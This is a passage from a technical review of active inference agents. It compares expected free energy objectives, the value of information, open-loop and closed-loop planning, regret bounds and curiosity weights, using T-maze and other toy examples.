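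That argument only works if "free energy in the future" means the EFE, and the FEF fits that description at least as well. Millidge and colleagues also tried to derive the EFE directly from expected surprise, using the agent's prior belief in place of the posterior in the standard derivation. This produces the right expression but averages it over the wrong distribution, one in which observations and hidden states are independent. In the maze, the cue would then carry no information about where the reward is. A different assumption corrects the average by making the prior and the posterior equal, but then no observation ever changes a belief. Both versions rule out the learning that the information term is supposed to measure.

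In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single definition could yield all four formulas for expected free energy in the literature. Two of the formulas add ambiguity to risk, with risk measured over observations in one and over hidden states in the other. The third combines information gain with pragmatic value, and the fourth combines the entropy of the predicted states with an energy term. To keep the derivations sound, they separate a forecast distribution, which represents the agent's predictions, from a target distribution, which represents its preferences.

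The unification is only partial. Starting from risk over observations recovers every formula: the information-gain version equals the starting formula, and the other two are upper bounds on it. But nobody has derived this starting point from first principles. Risk over states does have a derivation, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. But starting there recovers only the entropy formula, not the version with information gain and pragmatic value.

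The previous section showed that when a designer defines risk over states and gives the junction and the cue location equal preference, going to the cue can lose its whole advantage over staying put. This definition, which is the one with a derivation behind it, may therefore fail to send the agent to the cue.

The unification also rules out some preferences over observations, because it requires the target to use the same likelihood as the agent's model. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and a sensor that identifies the state correctly 60 per cent of the time. A designer might want the first observation to occur 80 per cent of the time, but every mixture of the two states produces it between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities. This problem arises only when a design needs preferences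 over states and observations together. Programs that use only one kind work as before, but a designer cannot assume that a result from one kind carries over to the other.

In 2023, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues offered a newer defence, which Champion and colleagues discuss. It starts from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such a system each observation identifies the hidden state, so risk over states equals risk over observations and the four formulas agree. Ambiguity is then practically zero, but Friston, Da Costa and colleagues keep the term in applications so that the agent seeks unambiguous situations. In a T-maze that met this condition, the agent could see from anywhere which side held the reward, so it would not need a cue. The proof therefore does not cover the cases in which a cue is useful, and Champion and colleagues regard the general relationship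 between the two free energies as an open question.

### Building the information term back in

Two derivations from 2026 instead start from a form of ordinary variational free energy and add something that makes the agent seek information.

Nuijten and colleagues multiply the agent's generative model and preferences by extra factors, called epistemic priors. One favours plans that keep many future states open, another favours states in which the agent can predict its observations well, and the third favours observations that teach the agent about an unknown quantity, such as which side holds the reward. Minimising ordinary free energy on this enlarged model amounts to minimising the expected free energy plus a complexity penalty for moving beliefs away from the model's predictions.

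This shows that an agent can plan to seek information using the same kind of calculation that it uses for perception, but not that the calculation requires it to do so. Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the priors to produce the decomposition, and that the priors do not express beliefs anyone would hold in advance. A designer could use the same algebra with the exponents reversed to get an agent that avoids information. Unusually, the priors also depend on the beliefs the agent is still working out, so the program has to search for beliefs and priors that fit each other. In the T-maze, this search took 5,000 optimisation steps for every planning step and converged reliably.

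The experiments compare this objective with two others that lack the epistemic priors. The first is plain free energy with preferences, which tends to be optimistic because it treats lucky chance events as if the agent could arrange them. The second adds a correction for that optimism. In the T-maze from the first section, the agents using these two objectives never visited the cue, while the agent with epistemic priors visited it and found the reward in all 200 episodes.

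The Reactivity Maze from the previous section is harder because it also offers a safe exit with a smaller, guaranteed reward. The agent with epistemic priors earned the full reward in every episode, again out of 200. The plain agent always took the safe exit. The corrected agent reached the right goal in 17 per cent of episodes and took the safe exit in 64 per cent. Neither the plain agent nor the corrected agent ever read the cue.

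*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* reports the same pattern in a 100-episode version with a slightly smaller penalty on the cue action. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes and the corrected agent in 44 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. An appendix calls the corrected agent's policy "cue-averse", which is a fair description of its behaviour. The agent avoids the cue because the cue action has a lower prior probability and uses up a move, not because the objective penalises information.

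The agent with epistemic priors did no better than the corrected agent in a third environment, DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. Over 100 episodes, both succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the plain agent. The agent sees the key and the door as it moves around, so it never has to choose between making progress and gathering information. A designer who compared the objectives only on tasks like this could conclude that the information term does nothing.

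Kouw gets a similar result with a constraint. Kouw first fixes the agent's predictions to those of its model and proves that the free energy then contains only the prior over actions and the preferences. The agent is therefore indifferent to information, as in the FEF with preferences times posterior. Kouw then requires the expected information gain to be at least the entropy of the preference prior, which measures how widely the preferences are spread.

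The program enforces this requirement by adjusting the information weight described in the first section. The weight is zero if the agent would gather enough information anyway; otherwise, the program raises it until the agent meets the requirement. If no policy can meet the requirement, the weight rises to a cap, which Kouw set at 1,000.

In the T-maze, the constrained agent visited the cue in all 200 trials and reached the rewarded arm in two moves every time. Ordinary expected free energy (EFE) planning did equally well, while 18 per cent of the Q-MDP planner's guesses were wrong. The result confirms that the constraint works but can't show whether it improves on EFE.

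A second task separates the two. Here the cue lies at the end of a dead-end corridor, several steps away from both goals.

| Agent, 200 trials | Visited the cue | Reached the rewarded goal |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 100% | 84% |
| EFE | 0% | 45% |
| EFE, loss-averse preferences | 100% | over 99% |
| Q-MDP | 1% | 37% |

The ordinary EFE agent never went to the cue, although its objective favours gaining information. Its preferences assigned a probability of 0.998 to a reward and 0.001 each to a loss and to seeing no outcome yet. A step without a reward therefore scores 6.9 nats worse than a step with one, while the cue can supply at most 0.693 nats. Changing the preferences helped more than changing the objective. When Kouw changed them so that a blind gamble was worse than waiting, the agent with the same objective went to the cue in every trial and missed the rewarded goal only once.

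The constrained agent's success also depended heavily on an extreme setting. In this task the constraint required more information than any policy could provide, so the weight rose to its cap, a thousand times its value in ordinary expected free energy. The designer's cap therefore determined the weight, although Kouw presents it as something the program solves for instead of something the designer tunes. With this weight, the agent lost 16 per cent of its trials because it stayed in the corridor after reading the cue, where no goal was within its six-step planning horizon.

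A requirement to gather information also does not specify which information the agent will gather. In Kouw's last task, a cue shows where the reward is, and a gate in another direction leads somewhere the agent does not know. The agent has time for only one in each trial, though it remembers what it learns about the gate. The constrained agent tried the gate in each of the first 29 trials, so it had to guess where the reward was, and it guessed correctly 34 per cent of the time. By then it had little left to learn about the gate, and in every later trial it went to the cue and found the reward. An EFE agent with the same interest in the gate stopped trying it after 15 trials and did better overall, with 95.5 per cent correct against 90.5 per cent.

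### When the sign makes no difference

Engineers often describe a moving system with linear equations and Gaussian noise, because a standard method, the Kalman filter, can then track it exactly. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) reports that Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that every policy has the same epistemic value in these models. Giving epistemic value more or less weight therefore doesn't change which policy the agent chooses.

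The reason is clearest with a single quantity, such as a robot's position on a line. If V is the variance of the robot's predicted position and R is the variance of the noise in its sensor, then

information gain = ½ ln((V + R) / R)

The expected information gain doesn't depend on the predicted position. In the standard model, an action shifts the position by a known amount, which moves the centre of the prediction but leaves both variances unchanged. With V = 2 and R = 1, the expected gain is 0.55 nats whether the robot stays at 0 or moves to 2. Because the gain is the same for every policy, it can't affect the choice between them, whether the objective adds it, subtracts it or leaves it out. An information-seeking agent and an information-averse one will therefore behave identically in this model.

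Information matters again when actions can change one of the variances. Koudahl and colleagues, considering the epistemic term on its own, found that this happens if the action changes the rule by which the system moves, and so affects how uncertain the prediction is. The 2026 work instead lets the sensor's noise depend on the robot's position. Suppose the noise variance is 1 at position 0 and grows with the square of the distance, reaching 5 at position 2. Staying at 0 still yields 0.55 nats, but moving to 2 now yields only 0.17. The same mechanism drew one of the two agents in the continuous T-maze to the cue.

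Control engineers have known this phenomenon since the 1970s as the dual effect, in which an action changes both the state of a system and how well the controller will know that state. The software library cpomdp, which is connected with the 2026 work, includes a check for it. If a user tries to replace an agent of this kind with a fixed Kalman filter, the library blocks the change and reports an error, because the replacement would silently remove the agent's reason to go where its sensor works best.

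When the noise varies between positions, the sign of the information term matters again. If the two positions are otherwise equally good, an agent that minimises expected free energy stays at 0, where its sensor is less noisy, while an agent that minimises the FEF with preferences in place of the likelihood moves to 2, where its sensor is noisier.

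## Setting the planning depth and the weight on information

An agent that maximizes only reward can still go to the cue if it plans ahead and accounts for what it will learn along the way. Besides choosing an objective, a designer therefore has to decide how the agent plans and how much weight its score gives to information, two settings that correct different mistakes.

### What an observation is worth

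In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the reward a decision-maker would give up to have it. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, applies an extension of this definition to agents that cannot see the state of the world directly. (POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical description of such problems.) For a single decision, the value of an observation is

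value = Σ P(o) max R(b_o, a) − max R(b, a)

The sum runs over the possible observations o, and each maximum is over the available actions a. R(b, a) is the reward the agent expects from action a under belief b, and b_o is its belief after observing o.

In the running example, the correct arm gives a reward nine times in ten, and the log preferences of +1 and −1 serve as the rewards. Without the cue, the agent can expect at best 0 from an arm. After reading a perfect cue, it enters the correct arm and expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that maximizes only expected reward should therefore read the cue if the penalty for doing so is below 0.8.

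This value is never negative. If the agent reads the cue but takes the action it would have taken anyway, its expected reward stays the same, because its beliefs after the possible readings average out to its original belief. Choosing the best action for each reading can only match or improve on that. The value is an average under the agent's own model, so a particular reading can still mislead the agent. It also excludes any penalty for observing.

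Value in this sense differs from information gain. If the cue is right only 80 per cent of the time, its value falls from 0.8 to 0.48, which is 60 per cent of a perfect cue's value, while its information gain falls to 28 per cent. For an agent that is already 90 per cent sure of the left arm, this weaker cue still provides 0.073 nats of information but has zero value, because the agent would go left whatever the cue showed.

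### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

Now suppose that each visit to the cue carries a penalty of 0.5 and that the agent has two moves. Once it enters an arm, it must stay there, and it draws a new payoff at every step it spends there.

An open-loop planner scores fixed sequences of actions as if nothing it observed along the way would change its beliefs. It carries its belief forward using only the rules for how states change:

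b′(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

A closed-loop planner also applies Bayes' rule to each observation it might make, so its forecast branches:

b′(s′ | o′) ∝ P(o′ | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

After an imagined visit to the cue, the open-loop planner still gives each side a probability of one half. The closed-loop planner has two equally likely branches, and the side is known in each.

The closed-loop reward maximiser therefore visits the cue. It loses 0.5 by doing so, then enters the correct arm for an expected 0.8, and the total of 0.3 is more than the 0 it expects from guessing. The open-loop reward maximiser scores "cue, then left arm" at −0.5 because it expects the arm to be wrong half the time, so it prefers to guess or stand still.

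Wei proves that closed-loop planning never has a lower expected reward than open-loop planning, whatever the agent's belief and first action. In the maze, an agent that gives the left side probability p can expect 0.8 × |2p − 1| from its better arm. This is zero when p is one half and rises to 0.8 when the agent is certain of the side. The cue takes the agent from p = 1/2 to certainty, so a closed-loop planner expects 0.8 from choosing an arm after seeing it. An open-loop planner averages the two possible beliefs before choosing an arm, which returns p to one half and the expected reward to zero.

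An open-loop planner still observes the world while it acts, so if it happens to reach the cue, it updates its beliefs, plans again and goes to the correct arm. This explains why the agent in the first section, which had only the pragmatic term, used the cue's information well but had no preference for seeking it. With no penalty for visiting the cue, every fixed sequence of actions had the same expected reward, and even a small penalty would have made the agent avoid the cue.

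This distinction also bears on a familiar argument for active inference. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) recasts the T-maze as a gambling game with three arms, where the middle one serves as the cue and the player cannot switch between the other two. The paper argues that the game confounds agents built on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true only of fixed sequences, so the game is hard for open-loop planners, whatever theory they are based on. The rule "pull the middle arm, then the one it indicates" has a higher expected payoff than any fixed sequence, and a closed-loop reward maximiser finds it without any separate credit for information.

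Ordinary EFE planning is also open-loop. Wei shows that it uses the same beliefs as an open-loop planner but adds the information gain to the reward. This bonus can compensate for the planner's failure to consider how later observations could guide its actions. It is large enough to do so in the cost-free maze, but not with a cue cost of 0.5. An EFE agent that looks one move ahead then scores the cue at 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 and each arm at 0.368, so it chooses an arm without seeing the cue.

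A second open-loop step does not help this agent. The plan "cue, then arm" scores 0.193 + 0.368 = 0.561, while entering an arm and staying there scores 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736. The second score is too high because the open-loop planner counts the information from the second payoff as if the first had provided none. Together, two payoffs from the same arm provide only 0.514 nats.

### The useless cue

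Suppose that both arms give a reward half the time, whichever side the cue indicates. Reading the cue still tells the agent which side is marked as correct, but this no longer helps it get a reward. The reading therefore has zero value, and a reward maximiser would not give up any reward to get it.

The one-step EFE agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.693 to read the cue. Its information gain from the cue is the same as before, and every arm now scores 0 because the payoffs are worth nothing on average and reveal nothing about the side. With a penalty of 0.5, the cue scores 0.193 higher than any arm, so the agent takes a useless reading, although it declined a useful one at the same penalty.

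A designer can make information count for less by multiplying all the log preferences, including the cue's penalty, by a scale λ. Wei points out that this is equivalent to multiplying the information gain by 1/λ instead. With the scaled preferences, the useless cue scores 0.693 − 0.5λ, so the agent avoids it when λ is above about 1.39.

The same change does not help with the useful cue. A one-step agent chooses that cue over an arm only if 0.693 − 0.5λ is more than 0.368, that is, if λ is below 0.65. No single scale lets the one-step agent visit the useful cue and refuse the useless one. Closed-loop planning distinguishes the two cues because it counts the benefit of choosing a better arm after a useful reading.

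In the table, the first number in each cell is the best score for a plan that includes the cue, and the second is the best score for a plan without it.

| Planner | Scale λ | Useful cue, cost 0.5 | Useless cue, cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, closed-loop, two steps | 1 | 0.300 / 0: visits | −0.500 / 0: refuses |
| EFE, one step | 1 | 0.193 / 0.368: gambles | 0.193 / 0: visits |
| EFE, one step | 2 | −0.307 / 0.368: gambles | −0.307 / 0: refuses |
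| EFE, open-loop, two steps | 1 | 0.561 / 0.736: gambles | 0.386 / 0: visits |
| EFE, open-loop, two steps | 2 | 0.061 / 0.736: gambles | −0.307 / 0: refuses |
| EFE, closed-loop, two steps | 1 | 0.993 / 0.514: visits | 0.193 / 0: visits |
| EFE, closed-loop, two steps | 2 | 1.293 / 0.514: visits | −0.307 / 0: refuses |

Among the EFE agents, only the closed-loop planner with the stronger preferences gets both cases right. With better planning alone, the agent still accepts a penalty for useless information, and with stronger preferences alone, it still gambles. Scaling also works only because the visit carries a penalty. If visiting the useless cue carried no penalty, it would score 0.693 against 0 at every scale, although the visit would then do harm only if the agent had a better use for the time.

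van de Laar and colleagues included this case in their 2022 comparison of planning objectives. Their maze also has arms that the agent cannot leave, and their agents score all sixteen two-move sequences. In one setting both arms paid half the time, and the EFE agent still planned to visit the cue. Its favourite plan there, as in the other settings they plotted, was to go to the cue and stay.

An open-loop planner has that preference because it counts the cue's information twice. When the arms are right 90 per cent of the time, it assigns 1.386 nats to two steps at the cue, although the second reading can add nothing to the first. Going to the cue and then to an arm scores only 0.693 + 0.368 = 1.061 nats, because the planner assigns a probability of one half to picking the wrong arm, so its preferences for winning and losing cancel out.

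A poor second move in a plan does no harm if the agent replans before making it. Van de Laar and colleagues' EFE agent read the cue, replanned and went to the correct arm when the reward was likely and the preference for it strong. When the reward was unlikely and the preference weak, the agent learned the reward's location from the cue but returned to the junction without collecting it. These results come from a grid of reward probabilities and preference strengths, with ten runs at each point.

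The experimenters compared the expected free energy (EFE) agent with one that minimises a constrained Bethe free energy. The Bethe agent commits to one specific predicted outcome for each future step, chosen during planning. When reward was likely, it planned to visit the cue and then an arm, and when the cue was useless, it had no preference for going there. It also collected reward over a larger part of the grid than the EFE agent. This advantage depended on leaving the first move free of any preference for reward. When the experimenters applied the preference to both moves, the Bethe agent became greedy and its average reward dropped to one half in the parts of the grid where it had previously done well, while the EFE agent's results did not change.

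Both agents also did worse when the payoffs were almost perfectly reliable. Trying an arm then gives nearly as much information as the cue, so in some runs the agent started by guessing an arm, and if it guessed wrong, it could not leave that arm.

### Looking further ahead

*Sophisticated Inference* replaces the fixed sequences with a closed-loop search. For each action, the agent works out what it might observe, what it would then believe, and what it would do next. It adds the expected free energy of those later actions to that of the first action. "Sophisticated" is a term from economics for having beliefs about beliefs.

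Friston and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rat in a T-maze with a cue that was right 95 per cent of the time. Each of the 32 trials had two moves, and after the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left. The rat kept what it learned between trials, so it gradually stopped needing the cue. A rat using the two-step closed-loop search visited the cue until trial 16, when it began going straight to the left arm. A rat that looked only one move ahead made the same switch at trial 10.

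The less sophisticated rat therefore wasted fewer visits. Friston and colleagues call this paradoxical and explain that the one-step rat underestimates the cue's value. It counts the information but not the better choice that follows, so it gives up the cue at a lower level of confidence. Stopping early was an advantage because the reward had stopped moving. If the reward had later changed sides, the rat that had stopped checking would have been the first to choose the wrong side.

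A second experiment added a penalty of one for visiting the cue. The two-step rat still visited it, and switched to the left arm at trial 12. For the one-step rat, the penalty exceeded the value assigned to the information, so it stayed at the junction throughout. It avoided every shock, but learned nothing and never collected a reward.

In these experiments, the two-step rat both looks further ahead and allows for what it will learn. pymdp's *Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task* separates the two changes by comparing an open-loop planner with a closed-loop planner, which allows for what it will learn, at the same depth. In its first maze, both planners look two moves ahead, the log preferences are +2 for cheese and −6 for a shock, visiting the cue carries no penalty, and the cue is right 95 per cent of the time. Both agents go to the cue and then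 to the cheese, but the open-loop planner assigns a probability of 0.81 to visiting the cue first, while the closed-loop planner assigns 0.98.

The two agents go to the cue for different reasons, as well as differing in confidence, which is how the tutorial explains the gap. Working through the published settings reproduces both probabilities and gives the scores behind them. The open-loop planner's best plan is to visit the cue twice, which scores 0.99, mostly from counting the same information again. It scores "cue, then arm" at −0.81, worse than standing still, because it expects a shock half the time. The closed-loop planner scores a visit to the cue at about 2.27, mostly from the cheese it expects to find afterwards.

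Adding a penalty of one to the cue, with the other settings unchanged, makes the two planners behave differently. The open-loop planner's best plan is to stay at the junction for both moves. The closed-loop planner still goes to the cue, which scores about 1.28, against 0.69 for entering an arm. An agent that looks two moves ahead can therefore fail in the same way as Friston and colleagues' one-step rat if it plans as though it would learn nothing.

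In the tutorial's second maze, visiting the cue carries a penalty of 0.5, and the agent must return through the centre to reach an arm. The planners look four moves ahead, which is just enough to go to the cue, return and collect the cheese. Both still visit the cue, and its share of the first move is 0.54 for the open-loop planner and 0.81 for the closed-loop one. A planner with a shorter horizon would count the penalty for visiting the cue but not the cheese that the cue leads to.

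Planning depth matters even when the agent has nothing to learn. Friston and colleagues also placed the rat in an eight-by-eight grid where some squares gave it a shock and it preferred to be near the centre. The rat knew where every shock was. With a horizon of fewer than four moves, it got stuck behind a barrier of shocks close to the centre, because every route around the barrier began by moving away from the goal. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest path. Changing the weight on information could not have helped the stuck rat, because its model contained no uncertainty to resolve.

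Closed-loop search takes a lot of computation because the tree branches on both actions and observations. Friston and colleagues limit it by ending the search along any branch whose action or outcome has a probability below one in sixteen. The agent still counts how undesirable an unlikely outcome is in itself, but it does not work out what it would do afterwards. A designer worried about rare events should check this threshold, because a 5 per cent probability falls below it. The pymdp tutorial turns this pruning off in its first maze, which is small enough to search in full.

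### When active inference maximises reward

The table suggests planning in a closed loop with strong preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They make each state's probability in the preference prior proportional to exp(λR), where R is the state's reward. In the limit of infinite λ, only the states with the highest reward keep any probability.

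Under this condition, the standard open-loop scheme is guaranteed to choose optimal actions only when the agent plans one step ahead. The recursive scheme of *Sophisticated Inference* is optimal over any finite number of steps. It then coincides with backward induction, which solves the last decision first, for every situation the agent might be in, and uses each answer to solve the decision before it.

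The standard scheme can be suboptimal even when the agent sees the state of the world perfectly. If chance affects where an action leads, the best second action depends on where the first one took the agent, and a fixed sequence of actions can't adjust to that. It also can't adjust to what the agent learns about a hidden reward.

The one-step guarantee is also limited because it shows only that the choice is optimal for a problem with one move. In the maze with the 0.5 penalty for visiting the cue, the agent has two moves. A perfect reward maximiser that looks only one move ahead scores the cue at −0.5 and an arm at 0, so it gambles on an arm without seeing the cue.

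The theorems require the agent to know how its actions change the world and to infer hidden states exactly. The search in *Sophisticated Inference* is approximate, so the reward it collects in practice depends on how accurate its inferences are, as Da Costa and colleagues note. They still expect it to far outperform the standard scheme in most tasks where the aim is reward.

As the weight on information approaches zero relative to the weight on reward, the separate credit for information only breaks ties between plans with equal expected reward. A closed-loop agent loses little, because it still visits a cue that improves its later choices. An open-loop agent has no other reason to give up reward for a cue, so it skips any cue that lowers its expected reward, even slightly.

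### What Wei's regret bound supports

Most working agents use the open-loop scheme with moderate preferences, which the optimality theorems for longer horizons do not cover. Wei asks how far such an agent can fall short of the Bayes-optimal policy, the rule that maximises expected total reward given the agent's beliefs and all the updating it will do. The shortfall in reward is called regret. For an open-loop agent without the information term, Wei proves that

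regret ≤ D / (1 − d) + (K + 1) d R I / (1 − d)²

For the EFE agent, the upper limit is lower by

(K + 1) I / (1 − d)

The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. R is the size of the largest reward, and I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. K caps how much more often the agent reaches any given situation than the Bayes-optimal policy does. D measures how much worse the Bayes-optimal policy's actions score when the open-loop planner evaluates them.

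The information term modestly reduces the upper bound on regret. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it removes one ninth of the second term. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives much more weight to distant rewards, it removes about 1 per cent. A smaller upper bound also does not prove that the EFE agent's actual regret is lower.

Wei needs several assumptions for this result. The preferences must be strong enough that, on average, an observation raises the agent's expected reward by more than it reduces the information left to gain. The EFE agent must also be no further from the Bayes-optimal policy than the plain open-loop agent, by the measure that defines D. This is plausible for an agent that seeks information, but it assumes part of what a reader might want the theorem to show.

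The most restrictive assumption is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. Wei uses it to replace √(2I) with I, which is valid only when I is at least 2. The T-maze, where researchers have mostly studied cue-seeking, can provide only 0.693 nats in total, so the theorem does not apply to it. A step that provides 2 nats must distinguish at least eight possibilities, and an agent can't keep gaining that much from a finite set of facts that never change. Wei calls the assumption conservative and notes that in many tasks the agent soon has little left to learn, in which case the policies differ little.

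Another of Wei's results explains why information gain is an imperfect substitute for the value of information. The advantage of closed-loop over open-loop beliefs is at most

R √(2I) / (1 − d)

where I is now the information gain of the observation in question. An observation that provides no information therefore has no value, and one that provides a little can have only limited value. But the inequality sets no minimum, so an observation can be highly informative and worth nothing, as the useless cue is. When Wei concludes that EFE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, the approximation holds only as far as the information on offer is information the agent can use.

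Wei also warns that the information term can distract an agent from its task, even when the agent plans in a closed loop. A closed-loop planner already accounts for the full effect of information on its reward. The EFE version adds the information gain to this, so it counts useful information twice and also gives credit for useless information. Wei proposes raising λ until the available reward outweighs the available information. The right value depends on the environment, and a designer who does not know how much there is to learn cannot calculate it in advance.

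### How much curiosity is enough

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, approach the same setting from the other side and ask how large the weight on information has to be. Their agent repeatedly chooses a query x, such as where to take a measurement, and picks the one that maximises

β × information gain − expected cost

The cost is never negative, and β is the curiosity coefficient. It does the same job as 1/λ, so a large β means that information counts for a lot. Curiosity is sufficient if

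β ≥ min over x of (expected cost of x / information gain of x)

At least one available query must therefore have a weighted expected information gain at least as large as its expected cost. The agent's best score is then zero or more, and since it always chooses the query with the best score, the expected cost of each query it makes is at most β times the information it expects to gain. The agent's initial uncertainty H₀ is finite, which limits how much it can learn and therefore the total cost.

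The first theorem concerns learning. If curiosity is sufficient at every step, the agent needs at most

T = β H₀ / (A ε)

steps to bring the expected probability of all the wrong hypotheses together down to ε. β is now the largest value used along the way. A measures how much more costly the outcomes would be, on average, if the wrong hypotheses were true, taken at the step where the difference is smallest. With two equally likely hypotheses, a β of 2, an A of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the guarantee takes effect after 278 steps. The appendix proves the bound for the average over all the steps and not for the last one, as the theorem states. Exact Bayesian updating with a correct model closes that gap, because the expected probability of the truth never falls.

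The second theorem concerns reward, for an agent that models an unknown function with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical tool for smooth functions. Its upper limit on total regret is the sum of three terms: β times the most information that T queries could provide, a term that grows with the square root of T times that same amount of information, and the total error in the agent's cost estimates. Li and colleagues call this no-regret optimisation, meaning that the average regret per query shrinks towards zero, though the total may keep growing. The theorem guarantees this only if the available information grows slowly, β stays bounded and the errors in the cost estimates die away. If the agent is wrong about costs by a constant amount, the limit grows in proportion to T, however curious the agent is.

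Li and colleagues call their results the first theoretical guarantee for agents that minimise expected free energy, although Wei's bound came two years earlier. Neither guarantee implies the other. In Li and colleagues' setting, the agent can make any query at any time, so there is no equivalent of an arm it cannot leave or a cue whose benefit comes two moves later. Their theorems cover the weight on information but not planning depth.

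To apply the condition to the maze, suppose the cost of an outcome is its shortfall from a reward: 0 for a reward, 2 for an empty arm, 1 for a neutral observation and 1.5 for a cue reading, including the price of the visit. The ratio of cost to information is 1.5 / 0.693, or about 2.16, for the cue and 1 / 0.368, or about 2.72, for an arm. Curiosity is therefore sufficient from 2.16 upwards, about twice the weight in ordinary expected free energy. The one-step agent does visit the useful cue at that level, but it would already do so from about 1.54, so the condition requires more curiosity than the agent needs. At 2.16 the agent would also accept a price of up to 1.5 for a useless reading, which is more than the highest price at which a useful one is worthwhile.

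The learning theorem gives no guarantee in this maze, even for a perfect cue. Li and colleagues measure how well a query distinguishes the hypotheses by the difference in expected cost. A cue reading has the same cost whichever side it shows, so A is zero and the number of steps the theorem requires is infinite, although a single visit to the cue reveals the correct side.

A related problem arises once the agent knows the side. The correct arm still fails one time in ten, so its expected cost is 0.2. With that cost and no information left to gain, no finite β satisfies the condition. More generally, if every action carries some unavoidable cost, the β required rises without limit as the agent runs out of things to learn. Li and colleagues suggest raising β when little information is available, but elsewhere they suggest starting with a large β and reducing it as the agent becomes more confident.

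The first of four sets of experiments used a small artificial problem with a handful of hypotheses and β set to 2, 0.8 or 0.05. The agent needed enough curiosity to settle on the truth. It learned faster when it started closer to the truth or when the hypotheses were easier to tell apart, and it stalled when the wrong hypotheses predicted lower costs than the true one. In the second set, the agent searched for the best point on a one-dimensional curve. The smallest of the four coefficients tested, 0.3, gave the lowest regret, and larger values, up to 6, led to more queries that only gathered information.

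In the third task, sensors in a simulated plume of pollution had to locate its source, estimate the wind or work out which of several sources were active, while avoiding readings that would saturate them. The weaker the link between a reading and the unknown quantity, the larger β had to be, but too large a β harmed the estimates as well as the reward. The last task was to allocate energy resources in a power grid by setting 40 quantities to balance four outcomes, with a β of 0.1, 1 or 10. Regret levelled off only when β was large enough, and raising β further made the agent lose more before it settled.

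The experiments are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. Li and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, and their error bars cover only a fifth of a standard deviation, so the curves look more clearly separated than the individual runs were. They recommend starting with a moderate β, raising it if the information term stays too small to affect the choices, and stopping when the estimates no longer improve.

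## When the model and the policy are learned

In most of the mazes so far, the designer wrote the agent's model. In less controlled settings, an agent has to learn at least part of its model from experience, and its experience depends on where it goes. If it stays away from the cue, it never learns what the cue's readings mean, so it never finds a reason to visit.

### Learning about the state and learning about the model

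The numbers in a generative model, such as the cue's reliability, are its parameters. Learning the reward's side helps only in the current trial because the side changes from trial to trial, but the cue's reliability stays the same, so what the agent learns about it also helps in every later trial.

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, divide epistemic value along these lines. With θ standing for the parameters, the expected free energy becomes

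G(π) = − E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[KL(q(θ | s, o) ‖ q(θ))]

The first two terms are the pragmatic value and the information gain about hidden states, as before. The third is the parameter information gain, which many authors call novelty. It measures how much an observation, together with the hidden state that produced it, would change the agent's beliefs about its own model.

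Agents usually store those beliefs as counts. For the cue, the agent counts how often the reading has matched the correct side and how often it has not, starting each count at a small positive number. It estimates the cue's reliability as matches divided by the total count.

Suppose the agent in the running example knows everything about the maze except the cue's reliability, and starts with both counts at one. It estimates the reliability at one half, so it expects a cue reading to give no information about the side. Visiting the cue has a parameter information gain of 0.193 nats, but entering either arm gives 0.368 nats about the side, so an agent that always takes its best-scoring move enters an arm and skips the cue. Both counts stay at one, so it makes the same choice in the next trial.

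The table shows how the cue's score would change if the agent did visit and every reading turned out to be correct.

| Correct readings so far | State information | Parameter information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.235 |
| 6 | 0.316 | 0.053 | 0.369 |
| 20 | 0.508 | 0.019 | 0.527 |

The agent would choose the cue over the arms after six correct readings, but it never visits the cue, so it never gets the first one. Some randomness in its choices can break this loop. Under the softmax rule, the agent goes to the cue on 24 per cent of first moves at a precision of 1, and on 11 per cent at a precision of 8.

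Smaller starting counts can also lead the agent to visit the cue. With a count of 0.1 for each outcome, the estimate is still one half, but the agent now expects the cue to be either almost always right or almost always wrong, and it could use either kind. A visit is worth 0.558 nats, more than an arm, so the agent chooses the cue. With the larger counts, it never learns to read the cue, although a designer might think of both settings as neutral.

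To learn whether the cue is truthful, the agent must visit it and also see a payoff, which shows which side was correct. A reading of "left" fits a truthful cue with the reward on the left just as well as a misleading cue with the reward on the right, so the reading alone doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the cue or the reward's location.

### The bad bootstrap

Tschantz and colleagues called this kind of loop a "bad bootstrap". An agent starts with a poor model, uses it to choose actions, and collects only the data those actions produce. Those data then confirm the model, or at least never contradict it.

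The demonstration used a simulated bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. At each step the bacterium senses whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can run forward or tumble, which turns it to a random new direction. A good policy runs when the concentration is rising and tumbles when it is falling. The bacterium's senses are reliable, but it has to learn what running and tumbling do.

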